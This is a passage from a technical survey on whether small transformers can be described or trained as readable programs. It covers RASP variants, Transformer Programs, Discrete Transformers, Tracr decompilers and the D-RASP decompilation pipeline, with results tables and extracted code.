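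Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) used RASP-L for a different purpose in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*. They wanted to predict which tasks show length generalization, meaning that a model trained on short inputs also gets longer ones right. They conjecture that a model tends to generalize this way when a short RASP-L program solves the task at every length and no shorter program works only on the training data. RASP-L leaves out operations that they expected to be hard to learn. A program can compare two indices or move to the next or previous one, but it can't do other arithmetic with them. This allows the shift by one but not the step `length - indices - 1` in the reverse program.

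Copying illustrates the conjecture. If all the tokens in a string are different, the induction program can copy it, because the current token always has exactly one earlier match. Transformers trained on such strings of up to 40 tokens copied 50-token strings perfectly. If the strings use only two symbols, almost every token has many matches, and a program would need arithmetic on indices to track its position. Transformers trained on these strings failed to copy longer ones.

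However, Zhou and colleagues claim only that RASP-L helps to predict which tasks generalize, not that the trained weights resemble the compiled program. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn, because a large transformer starts out mixing many computations chaotically.

D-RASP keeps softmax, which lets Huang and colleagues translate a trained transformer's weights into D-RASP. They also proved that a restricted version of the language, with rounded values and no access to positions, computes exactly the same functions as C-RASP.

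### What trained transformers learned instead

Weiss and colleagues wrote RASP programs for eight tasks and trained four transformers for each, using the sizes the programs required. The best of the four was at least 99.5% accurate on seven of the eight tasks. The researchers then compared pictures of the best transformer's attention with the program's selection matrices. The two appeared to match on only one task, the histogram with a start marker. The match was partial on reverse and absent on the other six tasks, which included sorting and checking brackets. They compared the two by eye and did not measure the overlap, but the differences were large enough to see.

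The reverse transformer had one head in each of its two layers. The second-layer head read from the opposite position, as `flip` does. In the program, the first layer computes the length by attending evenly to the whole sequence, but the trained head attended most to the last position. This could work as well, because the last index is the length minus 1. The program therefore correctly describes how the trained model moves tokens, but not where it gets the length.

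For sorting, the network used a different method from the program. The program counts how many tokens are smaller than each token, then moves each token to the position given by that count, which takes two layers. Yet transformers with only one layer still reached 99.0% on average, and their attention was fairly even across the sequence. Weiss and colleagues think these transformers used a kind of bucket sort. With only 100 possible tokens, one head could compute how often each occurred, and each position could then determine which token belonged there. This method is also easy to write as a program, so the mismatch doesn't show that RASP was the wrong language for this network, only that the researchers had written a different algorithm.

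Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024), in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, looked for such differences in the outputs, without comparing attention patterns. They trained one-layer, one-head transformers to copy strings of a's and b's, flip them by exchanging a and b, or reverse them. A RASP program of a few lines can do each task at any length. In one set of experiments, the training strings had 31 to 40 symbols, and every model failed as soon as the strings were longer than 40.

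On longer strings, the copying and flipping models mostly produced a correct beginning and then stopped too early, and on shorter strings they often made no errors. These models had to determine when to stop, which a RASP program never does because it always returns as many values as it receives. Their failures are therefore weak evidence about whether they had learned the copying itself. The reversing model's outputs were wrong from the start on longer strings, and it failed on shorter ones as well. It was nearly perfect at the lengths it was trained on, so it must have found a way of reversing that depended on those lengths. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because the RASP program for reversing needs two layers and the model had only one.

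Accuracy alone can't show which program a network follows. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wrote six RASP programs that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and compare it with the correct order, and two count to find duplicates. For each program, they used Gupta and colleagues' training method to produce 100 transformers that follow the same program but vary in architecture and weights. All 600 were more than 96% accurate, but their internal representations differed. On a scale from 0 to 1, different sorting programs had an average similarity of 0.43 to one another but only 0.01 to the counting programs.

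Even a network compiled from a program can depart from it when trained further. Lindner and colleagues compressed a Tracr network for sorting by training it to work with a smaller residual stream, while penalising differences from the original network's output at each layer. The compressed network sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original ones. The difference came from the variable that holds each token's target position. Tracr had given it a separate slot for every possible position, while the compressed network seemed to store it as a single number. The RASP program would be the same in both cases, because it doesn't specify how the network stores the variable.

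Training can also push a network towards a given program. For three of the tasks, including sorting, Weiss and colleagues trained more transformers with an added penalty for differences between their attention and the program's selection matrices. These transformers were at least 99% accurate, and their attention patterns looked similar to the program's. Transformers of this kind could therefore learn the hand-written solutions, although ordinary training had led to different ones for these tasks.

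## Can a transformer be trained so that its parts are programs?

Weiss and colleagues used a penalty to push transformers towards programs the researchers had already written. Friedman and colleagues train a constrained network without choosing a program in advance, then use a script to convert what it learns into Python. They call such a network a Transformer Program.

### The parts of a Transformer Program

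The residual stream of a Transformer Program consists of named variables, each in its own slot, rather than a sum of every component's output. Two variables, `tokens` and `positions`, are there from the start, and each attention head appends a new one. Every variable has $k$ possible values, and its slot contains a 1 for the current value and 0s for the others. With $L$ layers of $H$ such heads, the vector at each position has $(2 + LH)k$ entries.

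A head has three gates, one each for the query, the key and the value. Each gate is a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the variable the head reads. If the query and key gates both point to `positions` and the value gate points to `tokens`, the head chooses where to read by position and copies the token it finds there.

A predicate matrix determines which queries match which keys. It is a table of zeros and ones, with a row for each value of the query variable and a column for each value of the key variable. Each row contains exactly one 1, so a head can learn "if the query is 4, look for 3" but not "look for anything below 4", which the hand-written sorting program needs. Friedman and colleagues also tried matrices with several ones per row. These models were about as accurate, but their programs were harder to understand.

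The head then uses hard attention, reading only from the closest matching position, or from a start marker if no position matches. The RASP induction program's problem with "abaca" therefore can't arise.

A head that reads from one position at a time can't count, so Friedman and colleagues add numerical heads, which sum the values at all matching positions. If the value is 1 everywhere, the sum is the number of matches. Each MLP reads two variables and outputs one. The inputs have few possible values, so the script can run the MLP on every combination and save the results in a lookup table. A final classifier adds up weighted contributions from all the variables for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. Its weights are ordinary decimal numbers, which the script stores in a table next to the code.

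### Learning to choose

Gradient descent, the usual training method, works by small adjustments, but a gate either points to a variable or doesn't. During training, each gate and each row of a predicate matrix therefore contains a soft choice, which the Gumbel-Softmax formula computes:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp\big((z_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((z_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the learned score of option $i$, $g_i$ is random noise, and $\tau$ is the temperature. Without the noise, a gate with two options scored 2 and 1 gives them shares of 0.58 and 0.42 at a temperature of 3, so the head reads a mixture and training can still shift it either way. At 0.01, the weaker option's share is about $e^{-100}$. Friedman and colleagues lower the temperature from 3 to 0.01 during training. Afterwards they keep only the highest-scoring option for each choice, and the script turns the rows of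 each predicate matrix into the branches of an `if` statement.

### From "a1b2b2a" to 1

Their simplest example is a task with alternating letters and numbers. The input ends with a letter, and the network has to give the number that followed this letter earlier, or "unk" if the letter is new. For "a1b2b2a" the answer is 1. The network has two layers with one head each and no MLPs.

The first-layer head learned to copy the previous token into a new variable, `attn_1_outputs`. The start marker is at position 0.

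| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `tokens` | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 | a |
| `attn_1_outputs` | start | a | 1 | b | 2 | b | 2 |

The second-layer head takes its query from `tokens` and its key from `attn_1_outputs`. Its code, slightly shortened, is:

```python
def predicate_2(token, attn_1_output):
    if token == "a":
        return attn_1_output == "a"
    if token == "b":
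        return attn_1_output == "b"
    # likewise for "c" and "d"
```

pattern = select_closest(attn_1_outputs, tokens, predicate_2)
attn_2_outputs = aggregate(pattern, tokens)
```

The token at position 7 is "a", so the head searches the bottom row of the table for an "a". The only one is at position 2, where the token is 1, so the head copies the 1. This is an induction head, which the network learned from examples alone. The program made no errors on held-out sequences.

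The first-layer head is the previous-token head whose Python version lists the positions one by one. The program has to list them because the network represents positions as ten unrelated labels and can't find the previous position by subtracting 1.

### The results in 2023

Friedman and colleagues then trained Transformer Programs on the seven tasks that Weiss and colleagues had used to illustrate RASP. Inputs had at most 8 tokens, or 16 for the two bracket tasks. The best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right on five of the seven tasks. They got 98.40% right on double histogram (for each token, count how many different tokens occur as often as that token) and 75.69% on Most-Freq (list the different tokens from most to least frequent).

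A network could be highly accurate without having found the textbook algorithm. One sorting program, from a two-layer network, has about 300 lines and is more than 99% accurate, but part of it is guesswork that happens to work on short inputs. One head looks for a 1 at positions near the beginning and for a 4 at later positions. Finding a 1 makes 1 a more likely output at the first two positions, and finding a 4 makes 4 more likely at positions three to six. The most accurate sorting program has 635 lines, even after the script has removed code with no effect.

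This kind of guesswork works well on short inputs, and accuracy dropped when the researchers raised both the number of different tokens and the input length to 16. Standard transformers also got worse, but Transformer Programs scored more than 50 percentage points lower than them in the hardest setting.

Friedman and colleagues attribute the failures more to the training procedure than to the restrictions, because they could write correct programs by hand for many of the tasks that the networks failed to learn. They tested this on reversing with 16 symbols, using a network with two layers and one head per layer. This network can represent a general solution, but when trained from a random start it got only about 24% of tokens right. When they set the gates and predicate matrices by hand and trained the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9% and the other reached 80.8%. When they left only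 the gates of the second-layer head to training, accuracy was at most 20.2%. The network struggled to learn where to read, which is the part of the program that describes an operational component.

They also tested Transformer Programs on ordinary text, by training them to find the names of people, organisations and places in news sentences. The best one scored 76.1 F1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for a baseline that gives each word its most common tag. Both networks were small and started from the same pretrained word vectors, so the result doesn't show that the restrictions would be harmless in a large language model.

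The program for this task quite clearly separates moving information from recognising concepts. One head copies a variable from the previous word, and the classifier favours a place name if that variable has the value shared by "at" and "In". The copying takes a few simple rules. But the same value also covers "Saturday" and "match", so a reader has to look through a list of words to know what the head has copied.

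### An exact program can still be wrong

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) repeated the experiments with 2,160 networks and counted how many answers were entirely correct. On the Most-Freq task, accuracy was 82.89% when measured by token but 16.45% when measured by whole answer.

| Task | Tokens correct, Friedman and colleagues (%) | Tokens correct, Lee and colleagues (%) | Whole answers correct, Lee and colleagues (%) |
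|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.79 | 99.96 | 99.79 |
| Histogram | 100.00 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Double histogram | 98.40 | 98.41 | 97.45 |
| Sort | 99.83 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
| Most-Freq | 75.69 | 82.89 | 16.45 |
| Brackets, one type | 99.30 | 99.89 | 98.60 |
| Brackets, two types | 99.09 | 99.35 | 95.75 |

Even the histogram program, which counts how often each token occurs and scored 100%, had an error. Given seven 4s, it answered 6 at every position. The code showed that a numerical head correctly counted seven, but the classifier's table had columns only for the answers 1 to 6 because no training example had required a 7. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, each of which was right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven tokens.

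This example supports writing the description as code, because the program described the network exactly and reading it made the cause of a strange error obvious. Reading the code helped much less for Most-Freq. On the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, the program should have answered 4, 3, 1 but gave 4, 4, 1. It had counted the four 4s correctly. Without this count, 3 would have scored slightly higher than 4 for second place, by 15.89 to 15.80, but the count lowered the score for 3 by 8.58 and the score for 4 by only 1.45. A reader can't tell why from the code, because these numbers are just learned weights in the classifier's table. The program has 96 attention and MLP components and more than 2,000 lines, and Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors but not the ranking method as a whole.

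They also found that a network can lose much of its accuracy when it is turned into a program. A network for adding numbers got 90.50% of whole answers right while its choices were still soft. The program they extracted from it at that point got only 14.16%, because later parts of the network relied on the mixtures that soft choices produce. Lowering the temperature gradually gives the network time to adjust, but this often isn't enough. In five runs on double histogram, with training data that included more large counts, every network scored above 99.89% with soft choices, but one ended at 100% and the others between 32% and 97%.

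### Adaptive Transformer Programs

Lai-Dang, Kang and Son (2025), in *Adaptive Transformer Programs*, changed the training procedure and both kinds of head. As the temperature falls, their networks move from Gumbel-Softmax to a related formula that can give an option a share of exactly zero. Numerical heads also receive information about position. The largest change is to the other heads, which now combine the predicate with a graded score:

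$$A = g \cdot A_{\text{predicate}} + (1 - g) \cdot A_{\text{score}}$$

A small network sets $g$, between 0 and 1, according to how uncertain the predicate's choice appears to be.

In the experiments, token accuracy rose from 66.78% to 91.81% on double histogram and from 76.44% to 80.80% on Most-Freq. Programs also became shorter. The largest reduction was for sorting questions by type, where the line count dropped from 5,520 to 827 and accuracy fell slightly, from 84.2% to 83.6%. F1 on names in news text was also slightly lower, at 75.1 compared with 75.8 for the original method.

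The gain on double histogram looks less impressive given other results for the original method. Lai-Dang and colleagues measured 66.78% for the original method, but Friedman and colleagues had reported 98.40% and Lee and colleagues later got 98.41%. Results on this task vary widely between runs, so Lai-Dang and colleagues' low baseline may be due to chance. Lee and colleagues also built their own version of the adaptive method and tried it on Most-Freq, where it averaged 64.98% over five runs, compared with an average of 81.78% for the original method. Their version may differ in details that matter, but for now the improvement in accuracy isn't well established.

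The code may also no longer describe the network exactly. Whenever $g$ is between 0 and 1, a head's attention depends partly on the graded score, but the example programs that Lai-Dang and colleagues print contain only yes-or-no predicates. Running these predicates alone could produce a different attention pattern from the network's.

### Formulas instead of lookup tables

Each variable in a Transformer Program holds either a label from a fixed set or a bounded count, which makes arithmetic awkward. *Weights to Code* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) makes each variable a single ordinary number instead. In its Discrete Transformer, attention only moves numbers and MLPs only calculate with them. Each head learns to copy one number from one position. Each MLP consists of small independent units, which normally read two numbers and output one. The final answer is a weighted sum of all the variables.

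The approach follows MIPS, a method for recurrent networks, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a state forward. According to Zhang and colleagues, MIPS approximates this state with whole numbers after training, then searches for formulas that relate them. The Discrete Transformer doesn't need whole numbers, so it can also handle tasks such as computing the height of a falling object.

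Zhang and colleagues run the trained network on test data to work out what each part does, because they can't convert the weights directly into a program as Friedman and colleagues do.

They test two hypotheses about each head. The first is a fixed offset, meaning that the head nearly always reads from the same distance back. They accept it if enough of the attention falls on a single diagonal of the attention pattern. The second is a windowed extremum, meaning that the head reads from the largest or smallest of the last few numbers. They test this by checking how often the head reads from the correct position. Some heads fit neither hypothesis, but their outputs had no real effect on the answer in these tasks.

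For an MLP unit, they record its inputs and outputs and use symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. Then they start from the answer and replace each variable with its formula or pointer until only the input is left.

The task `parity_last2` shows what comes out. The input is a string of bits, and the answer at each position is 1 if the current bit and the previous one differ. In a more compact layout, the extracted program is:

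```python
V0 = bits                  # current bit
V1 = shift(bits, 1)        # head: fixed offset 1
V2 = shift(bits, 1)        # another head: fixed offset 1
V3 = (V1 - 0.41) * (V0 - 0.41) * 3.57 - 0.61    # MLP unit
output = -0.56*V3 + 0.17*V0 + 0.10*V2 + 0.07*V1
```

Two heads do the same job, and the numbers look arbitrary. Write $x$ for the current bit and $y$ for the previous one, so that `V1` and `V2` are both $y$. Multiplying out the MLP unit gives

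$$V_3 \approx 3.57xy - 1.46x - 1.46y - 0.01,$$

and putting this into the last line gives

$$\text{output} \approx 0.99x + 0.99y - 2.00xy + 0.01 .$$

The small deviations come from rounding the printed coefficients. The underlying formula is $x + y - 2xy$, which gives 0 for two equal bits and 1 for two different ones. A reader can check this simplified formula in their head but would learn little from the raw code, even though it runs.

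Zhang and colleagues took most of their tasks from the MIPS benchmark and added several with continuous values. The table gives the accuracy of the extracted programs.

| Task | MIPS | Discrete Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 whole-number tasks, including `parity_last2` | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Binary addition | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Balanced brackets | Not solved | 0.98 |
| Dividing a binary number by 3 (`div_3`) | Not solved | 0.67 |
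| Motion in a magnetic field (`magnetic`) | Not solved | 0.02 |
| 5 tasks with continuous values | Not applicable | Typical error of 0.009 or less |

The failures seem to come from training rather than extraction, and the programs are probably accurate descriptions of networks that never learned the task. On `magnetic`, the network's average squared error was 112, and the program's typical error of 10.6 is almost exactly the square root of that. The same holds for `div_3`.

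The 20 perfect scores don't cover tasks such as recognising palindromes, which Zhang and colleagues left out because their formula search couldn't express the rule. The scores do include parity over a whole sequence, which a hard-attention transformer can't normally compute. But in this setup the network receives its own earlier answers as input, so it only has to combine the last answer with the next bit.

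The restrictions partly determine which program the network learns. The network normally uses an MLP to find the larger of two numbers, but when the researchers removed the MLPs, a head learned to pick out the larger number directly. When they hid two recent values in a task about a spring, the network learned a different but equivalent formula. A restriction can also be too tight. The small network they tested failed at the parity of three bits when each MLP unit had two inputs, but succeeded when each had three.

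### What the restrictions cost

These programs describe their networks exactly or almost exactly, but nobody deploys the networks. We can't learn how GPT-2 or Claude finds names by reading the code of a Transformer Program that finds them. Lai-Dang and colleagues point out that their networks can't generate text of variable length, so the networks couldn't replace a language model even if they were accurate enough.

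Larger problems also make the programs much bigger. Lee and colleagues wrote a correct Transformer Program for Most-Freq by hand, using a lookup table that grows roughly as $N^V$ for inputs of length $N$ with $V$ different symbols. Their program for adding $n$-digit numbers needed $n + 2$ layers. They don't claim that these are the smallest solutions. Checking larger problems also takes longer. For double histogram, a logic solver took about 100 minutes to check all inputs of six symbols and hadn't finished with seven after eight hours, though it was still possible to run the program on all 279,936 seven-symbol inputs.

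If training is the main obstacle, one alternative is to write the weights directly. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent write a transformer's weights in code, test the network and revise it 30 to 50 times. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the agent, all 26 runs on 13 algorithmic tasks, including sorting and multiplication, reached 100% accuracy on new examples. Half the tasks needed no more than about 166 parameters. The agent mostly translated known algorithms into weights. For instance, to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, it repeated a three-unit block 1,000 times, each time subtracting the smaller number from the larger.

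The method did much worse on tasks with no known algorithm. The network for judging whether a film review is positive uses 1,515 hand-written word patterns and a crude rule for negation. On recognising paraphrases, the agent did no better than always giving the most common answer.

Mehta and colleagues also had a model describe each network in at most 200 words of English, then had a fresh copy of the model rebuild the network from that description. All the rebuilt networks for algorithmic tasks were 100% accurate. The model can solve these tasks without a description, so accuracy alone is weak evidence that the descriptions helped. But the rebuilt networks were also similar in size to the originals, with 1.74 times as many parameters on average, while networks built without the description had about 2,000 times as many. A short English text can evidently convey most of what matters about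 a network designed to be simple.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, is the nearest attempt to build readable language models at a larger scale, though it doesn't convert them fully to code. The researchers keep most of a model's weights at zero during training, so that each neuron has only a few connections. They then remove everything a given task doesn't need, and what remains is often small enough to draw on a whiteboard.

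OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* reports that, for a model of fixed size, setting more weights to zero makes it easier to interpret but less capable, while larger models can improve on both. So far, the researchers have struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In their post on *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they call weight-sparse models extremely expensive to train and deploy, and doubt that anyone will train frontier models this way. They have also begun to tie a sparse model's internal representations to those of an ordinary model, so that people could study the sparse model instead of the ordinary one.

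## Can a program be recovered from an ordinarily trained transformer?

Researchers can convert a Transformer Program into code because its designers restricted it for that purpose. To get a program from an ordinary transformer, they have to decompile it, which means turning its weights into code after training.

### Reversing a compiler

Early attempts used networks compiled from code. Tracr, a compiler by Lindner and colleagues, turns RASP programs into transformer weights, so it can produce enough pairs of programs and weights to train a second network to do the reverse. For *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated and compiled about 533,000 random programs of 5 to 12 lines. They trained a transformer to take the weights as input, one matrix at a time, and output the program.

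On 1,000 new programs, this decompiler reproduced the original code exactly in 26% of cases and produced code that gave the same outputs in 73%. In one pair with matching outputs, the only difference was that one program used `abs(x)` and the other `x if x > 0 else 0`, which are the same if `x` is a count. But a decompiler can match the outputs without recovering the original steps, because in a sample of 10,000 of the random programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as some other program in the dataset.

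Baker (2023), in *Inverse Tracr*, earlier trained a similar decompiler that got up to 73% of program tokens right. This is much weaker than getting 73% of whole programs right. If errors were independent, a 20-token program would be entirely correct only about once in 500 attempts.

Compiled networks are an easy case. Their sparse weights form clean geometric patterns, and they always use hard attention, as Sun and Toneva note. The weights of trained networks look almost random by comparison. Baker proposed closing the gap by first compressing the compiled networks and then training new networks from scratch to imitate each block of a compiled one. Even then, the new networks would be copying the compiled network's algorithm, while an ordinarily trained network has only the right answers to learn from. Size is another obstacle, because Thurnherr and Riesen's decompiler has about a thousand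 times as many parameters as the networks it can decompile.

### The four operations of D-RASP

In their 2026 work on decompiling, Huang and colleagues rewrite a transformer's equations as a program in D-RASP, their dialect of RASP, and then remove whatever the network doesn't need. They don't train a network to predict the program.

Every D-RASP variable holds a vector at each position. Two variables, `token` and `pos`, exist from the start, and four operations create the rest. `token` has a 1 in the slot for the current token and 0 elsewhere, and `pos` does the same for the current position.

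`select` takes a query variable $v_q$, a key variable $v_k$ and a matrix $A$. It gives each pair of positions a score, where RASP would give a yes or no:

$$\alpha(i,s) = v_q(i)^\top A\, v_k(s)$$

If both variables are `token`, $A$ is a table with a row for each possible query token and a column for each possible key token, and the formula looks up one cell. A simpler version uses only the key, so some positions get more attention whatever the query is.

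`aggregate` adds up one or more of these scores, applies softmax and averages a variable $w$ with the resulting weights:

$$a_{i,s} = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha_1(i,s) + \dots + \alpha_p(i,s)\big)}{\sum_{s' \le i} \exp\big(\alpha_1(i,s') + \dots + \alpha_p(i,s')\big)}, \qquad v(i) = \sum_{s \le i} a_{i,s}\, w(s)$$

`element_wise_op` represents an MLP. It applies some function $f$ at each position separately:

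$$v(i) = f\big(v_1(i), \dots, v_m(i)\big)$$

`project` converts a variable into scores for the next token, $p(i) = A\,v(i)$. The program adds up the scores from all its `project` lines to make its prediction.

### From weights to lines of code

The translation relies on multiplying out brackets. Before the first layer, the residual stream at position $i$ is $E\,\text{token}(i) + P\,\text{pos}(i)$, where $E$ and $P$ contain the model's vectors for tokens and positions. A head with query matrix $Q$ and key matrix $K$ computes the score

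$$\big(E\,\text{token}(i) + P\,\text{pos}(i)\big)^\top Q^\top K \,\big(E\,\text{token}(s) + P\,\text{pos}(s)\big),$$

which is a sum of four terms: token with token, token with position, position with token, and position with position. Each term becomes one `select` line. For token with token, the matrix $A$ is $E^\top Q^\top K E$, whose rows and columns stand for tokens. The dimensions of the residual stream, which usually have no meaning a person could name, have disappeared from the description.

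A transformer with one layer and one head becomes this program, with the matrices left out:

```
s1 = select(q=token, k=token)
s2 = select(q=token, k=pos)
s3 = select(q=pos, k=token)
s4 = select(q=pos, k=pos)
a1 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=token)
a2 = aggregate(s=s1+s2+s3+s4, v=pos)
m  = element_wise_op(token+pos+a1+a2)
logits1 = project(token)
logits2 = project(pos)
logits3 = project(a1)
logits4 = project(a2)
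logits5 = project(m)
prediction = softmax(logits1+logits2+logits3+logits4+logits5)
```

The head appears as two `aggregate` lines with the same attention, one for the tokens it carries over and one for the positions. Huang and colleagues prove that, under one condition, such a program gives exactly the same outputs as the transformer.

The condition concerns layer normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before each component reads it:

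$$\frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sqrt{\sigma^2(x) + \epsilon}}\,\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\bar x$ and $\sigma^2(x)$ are the mean and variance of the vector's entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The variance depends on the whole vector, so its token and position parts no longer contribute separately, and the brackets can't be multiplied out. The proof therefore assumes that replacing the division with a constant, which gives $(x - \bar{x})\gamma' + \beta$, doesn't change what the network does. In practice the researchers train these constants and check whether the network still gives the same answers. If it doesn't, decompilation normally stops.

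Deeper networks produce far longer programs. In a transformer with four heads per layer, each variable can pass through any head, which adds four new variables for every existing one. Where possible, the method also splits each MLP into separate functions of single variables, which doubles the total. The number of variables therefore grows tenfold with each layer, from 2 to 20, 200 and 2,000. In the fourth layer, every head needs a `select` line for each pairing of 2,000 query variables with 2,000 key variables. Four heads need $4 \times 2{,}000^2$, or 16 million lines, and the whole program has 16,201,616.

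### Cutting the program down

A shorter program is useful only if it still behaves like the network. Huang and colleagues measure this by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program makes the same prediction as the network at every position that counted in training. One differing token makes the whole input a mismatch. They call a program faithful if its match accuracy is at least 90%, a threshold they say they chose by common sense. (Matching outputs doesn't by itself establish that the inner steps match.)

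They start with causal pruning. They train a switch for each connection between two parts of the network, and one constant vector for each part that sends a signal. When a switch is off, the receiving part gets the sender's constant instead of the real signal, so the connection carries no information about the input. Training minimises

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{original} \,\|\, \text{pruned}) + \lambda \times (\text{expected number of connections kept}),$$

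where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the pruned network's predictions are from the original's. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter program that matches less well. The researchers try many values and keep the shortest program above 90%.

They avoid writing out all 16 million lines by first pruning connections between whole heads and MLPs, since each connection stands for many lines of the program. They then expand what is left into separate paths through the network, prune again, and finally prune individual query-key pairings.

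The remaining MLPs and matrices are still tables of learned numbers. For each MLP, the pipeline tries a library of simple functions, such as leaving the input unchanged or setting its largest entry to 1 and the rest to 0. It accepts a replacement if match accuracy stays high enough. It does the same for the matrices in `select` and `project`, with options including `k==q`, which matches equal values, `k==q-1`, which picks out the previous position, and uniform attention. If no library matrix fits, the pipeline pushes the learned matrix's entries towards zeros and whole numbers to make it easier to read.

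Most operations don't match anything in the library. In the published programs, the pipeline replaced 34% of `select` operations, 30% of `project` operations and 19% of MLPs. For the rest, a person has to study a heat map or a set of sample inputs and outputs.

The replacements can also lower accuracy. The pipeline tests a new matrix against 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy, not against the 90% threshold. Two of the published programs fall below 90%, one from 92% to 80% and the other from 94% to 86%. For each of these two tasks, Huang and colleagues also publish a program from another network that stays above 90%.

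### Two extracted programs

One task is to name the most frequent letter in a string. This is easier than the Most-Freq task for Transformer Programs, which asks for a full ranking. The network with four layers and four heads per layer, whose raw program has over 16 million lines, reduces to three, as does a network with one layer:

```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
logits     = project(inp=a1, op=(inp==out))
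prediction = softmax(logits)
```

The empty brackets mean that no selector is left. All attention scores are therefore 0, so softmax spreads the attention evenly. For "aab", the input is a start marker, the three letters and a separator, so the average of the `token` vectors is 2/5 in the slot for "a" and 1/5 in the slot for "b". The second line does not use the markers' shares. The matrix `inp==out` multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 to give that letter's score. "a" gets 4,000 and "b" gets 2,000, so the prediction is "a".

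The program doesn't need `selector_width` or any other way to recover whole numbers, because the shares have a common denominator and it can compare them directly to find the largest. An English label such as "finds the most common letter" would be just as accurate, but it would leave out that the heads only average.

The other example concerns brackets nested at most four deep, with "a" for an opening bracket and "b" for a closing one. At each position, the network has to list every symbol that may come next, including the end of the string. Its program is:

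```
a1         = aggregate(s=[], v=token)
new_a1     = element_wise_op(a1)
logits     = project(inp=new_a1, op=(inp==out))
prediction = sigmoid(logits)
```

Attention is even again, so `a1` holds the shares of "a", "b" and the start marker. The sigmoid function judges each symbol separately, and a symbol is allowed if its score is positive. Writing # for the number of times a symbol has occurred, the rules are:

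- "a" may follow if $\#a - \#b < 4 \cdot \#\text{start}$
- "b" may follow if $\#a > \#b$
- the string may end if $\#a = \#b$

There is only ever one start marker, so the first rule requires fewer than four open brackets. The marker looks redundant, but the MLP receives shares and not counts. After "aaaa", the share of "a" is 4/5. To tell whether that means four open brackets or forty, the MLP needs the marker's share of 1/5 as a unit of measurement. The rules work in the same way on shares:

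| Read so far | Share of a | Share of b | Share of start | "a" next? | "b" next? | End? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| a | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| aaaa | 4/5 | 0 | 1/5 | No | Yes | No |
| aaaab | 4/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | Yes | Yes | No |
| aaaabbbb | 4/9 | 4/9 | 1/9 | Yes | No | Yes |

After "aaaa", the difference between the shares is 4/5, which isn't less than four times 1/5, so a fifth opening bracket is not allowed. After one closing bracket, the difference is 3/6, which is less than four times 1/6, so an opening bracket is allowed again.

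However, the extracted code doesn't contain these inequalities. Its second line is still the network's own MLP, because nothing in the library matched it, and the researchers worked out the inequalities from the MLP's outputs on sample inputs. The program describes exactly how information moves between positions, but a human reader has to work out how the MLP makes the decision.

A program's line count can make it look simpler than it is. A program for sorting numbers has five lines, but one of them contains a learned table with more than 22,000 cells.

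### Which networks could be decompiled

Huang and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style networks, with one to four layers, on 11 algorithmic tasks and 17 formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings that follow some rule, such as having an even number of a's. Training inputs had at most 50 tokens, and test inputs had up to 150. The researchers counted a network as length-generalizing if it got at least 90% of the longest test inputs right. This table uses the best network for each task.

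| | Length-generalizing | Decompiled | Not length-generalizing | Decompiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalize to longer inputs when a short RASP program solves the task, and their evidence was that such programs exist. Huang and colleagues support the conjecture by showing that the trained networks often compute something very close to such a program.

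The nine-out-of-fourteen result on formal languages is weaker evidence about operational components than it looks, because three of the nine programs contain no attention. For strings made only of 1s, the program is a fixed list of allowed symbols. For strings that alternate 1 and 0, and for runs of a's, b's, c's, d's and e's in that order, one table that looks up the current symbol is enough.

The algorithmic tasks give more evidence about how information moves. For copying a string without repeated tokens, the pipeline recovered the induction program automatically, with `k==q-1` in the first selector and `k==q` in the second. The sorting network writes out its answer one number at a time. If it is given 10, 15, 4 and 9 and has just written 9, its head attends most to numbers slightly larger than 9, so 10 gets the most weight, and the MLP then makes the choice definite. Decompiling found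 this method without anyone having put it in, and it differs from the RASP sorting program that Weiss and colleagues wrote, which counts how many tokens are smaller than each one.

In another copying task, tokens can repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens cannot, as in "abaca", a string on which the simple induction program fails. Suppose the network has written "aba" and has to continue. In the original string, both "b" and "c" follow an "a", but only "c" follows "ba". After 3,300 training steps, the network added two selectors together. One favoured positions just after a copy of the current token, and the other favoured positions two places after a copy of the previous token. Only the position of "c" scored on both. By the end of training, the network instead used an MLP to combine each token with the two before it into a single variable, and the head then matched these combinations.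 Copying accuracy was nearly perfect both times, so it did not reveal the change.

### How programs differ from circuits

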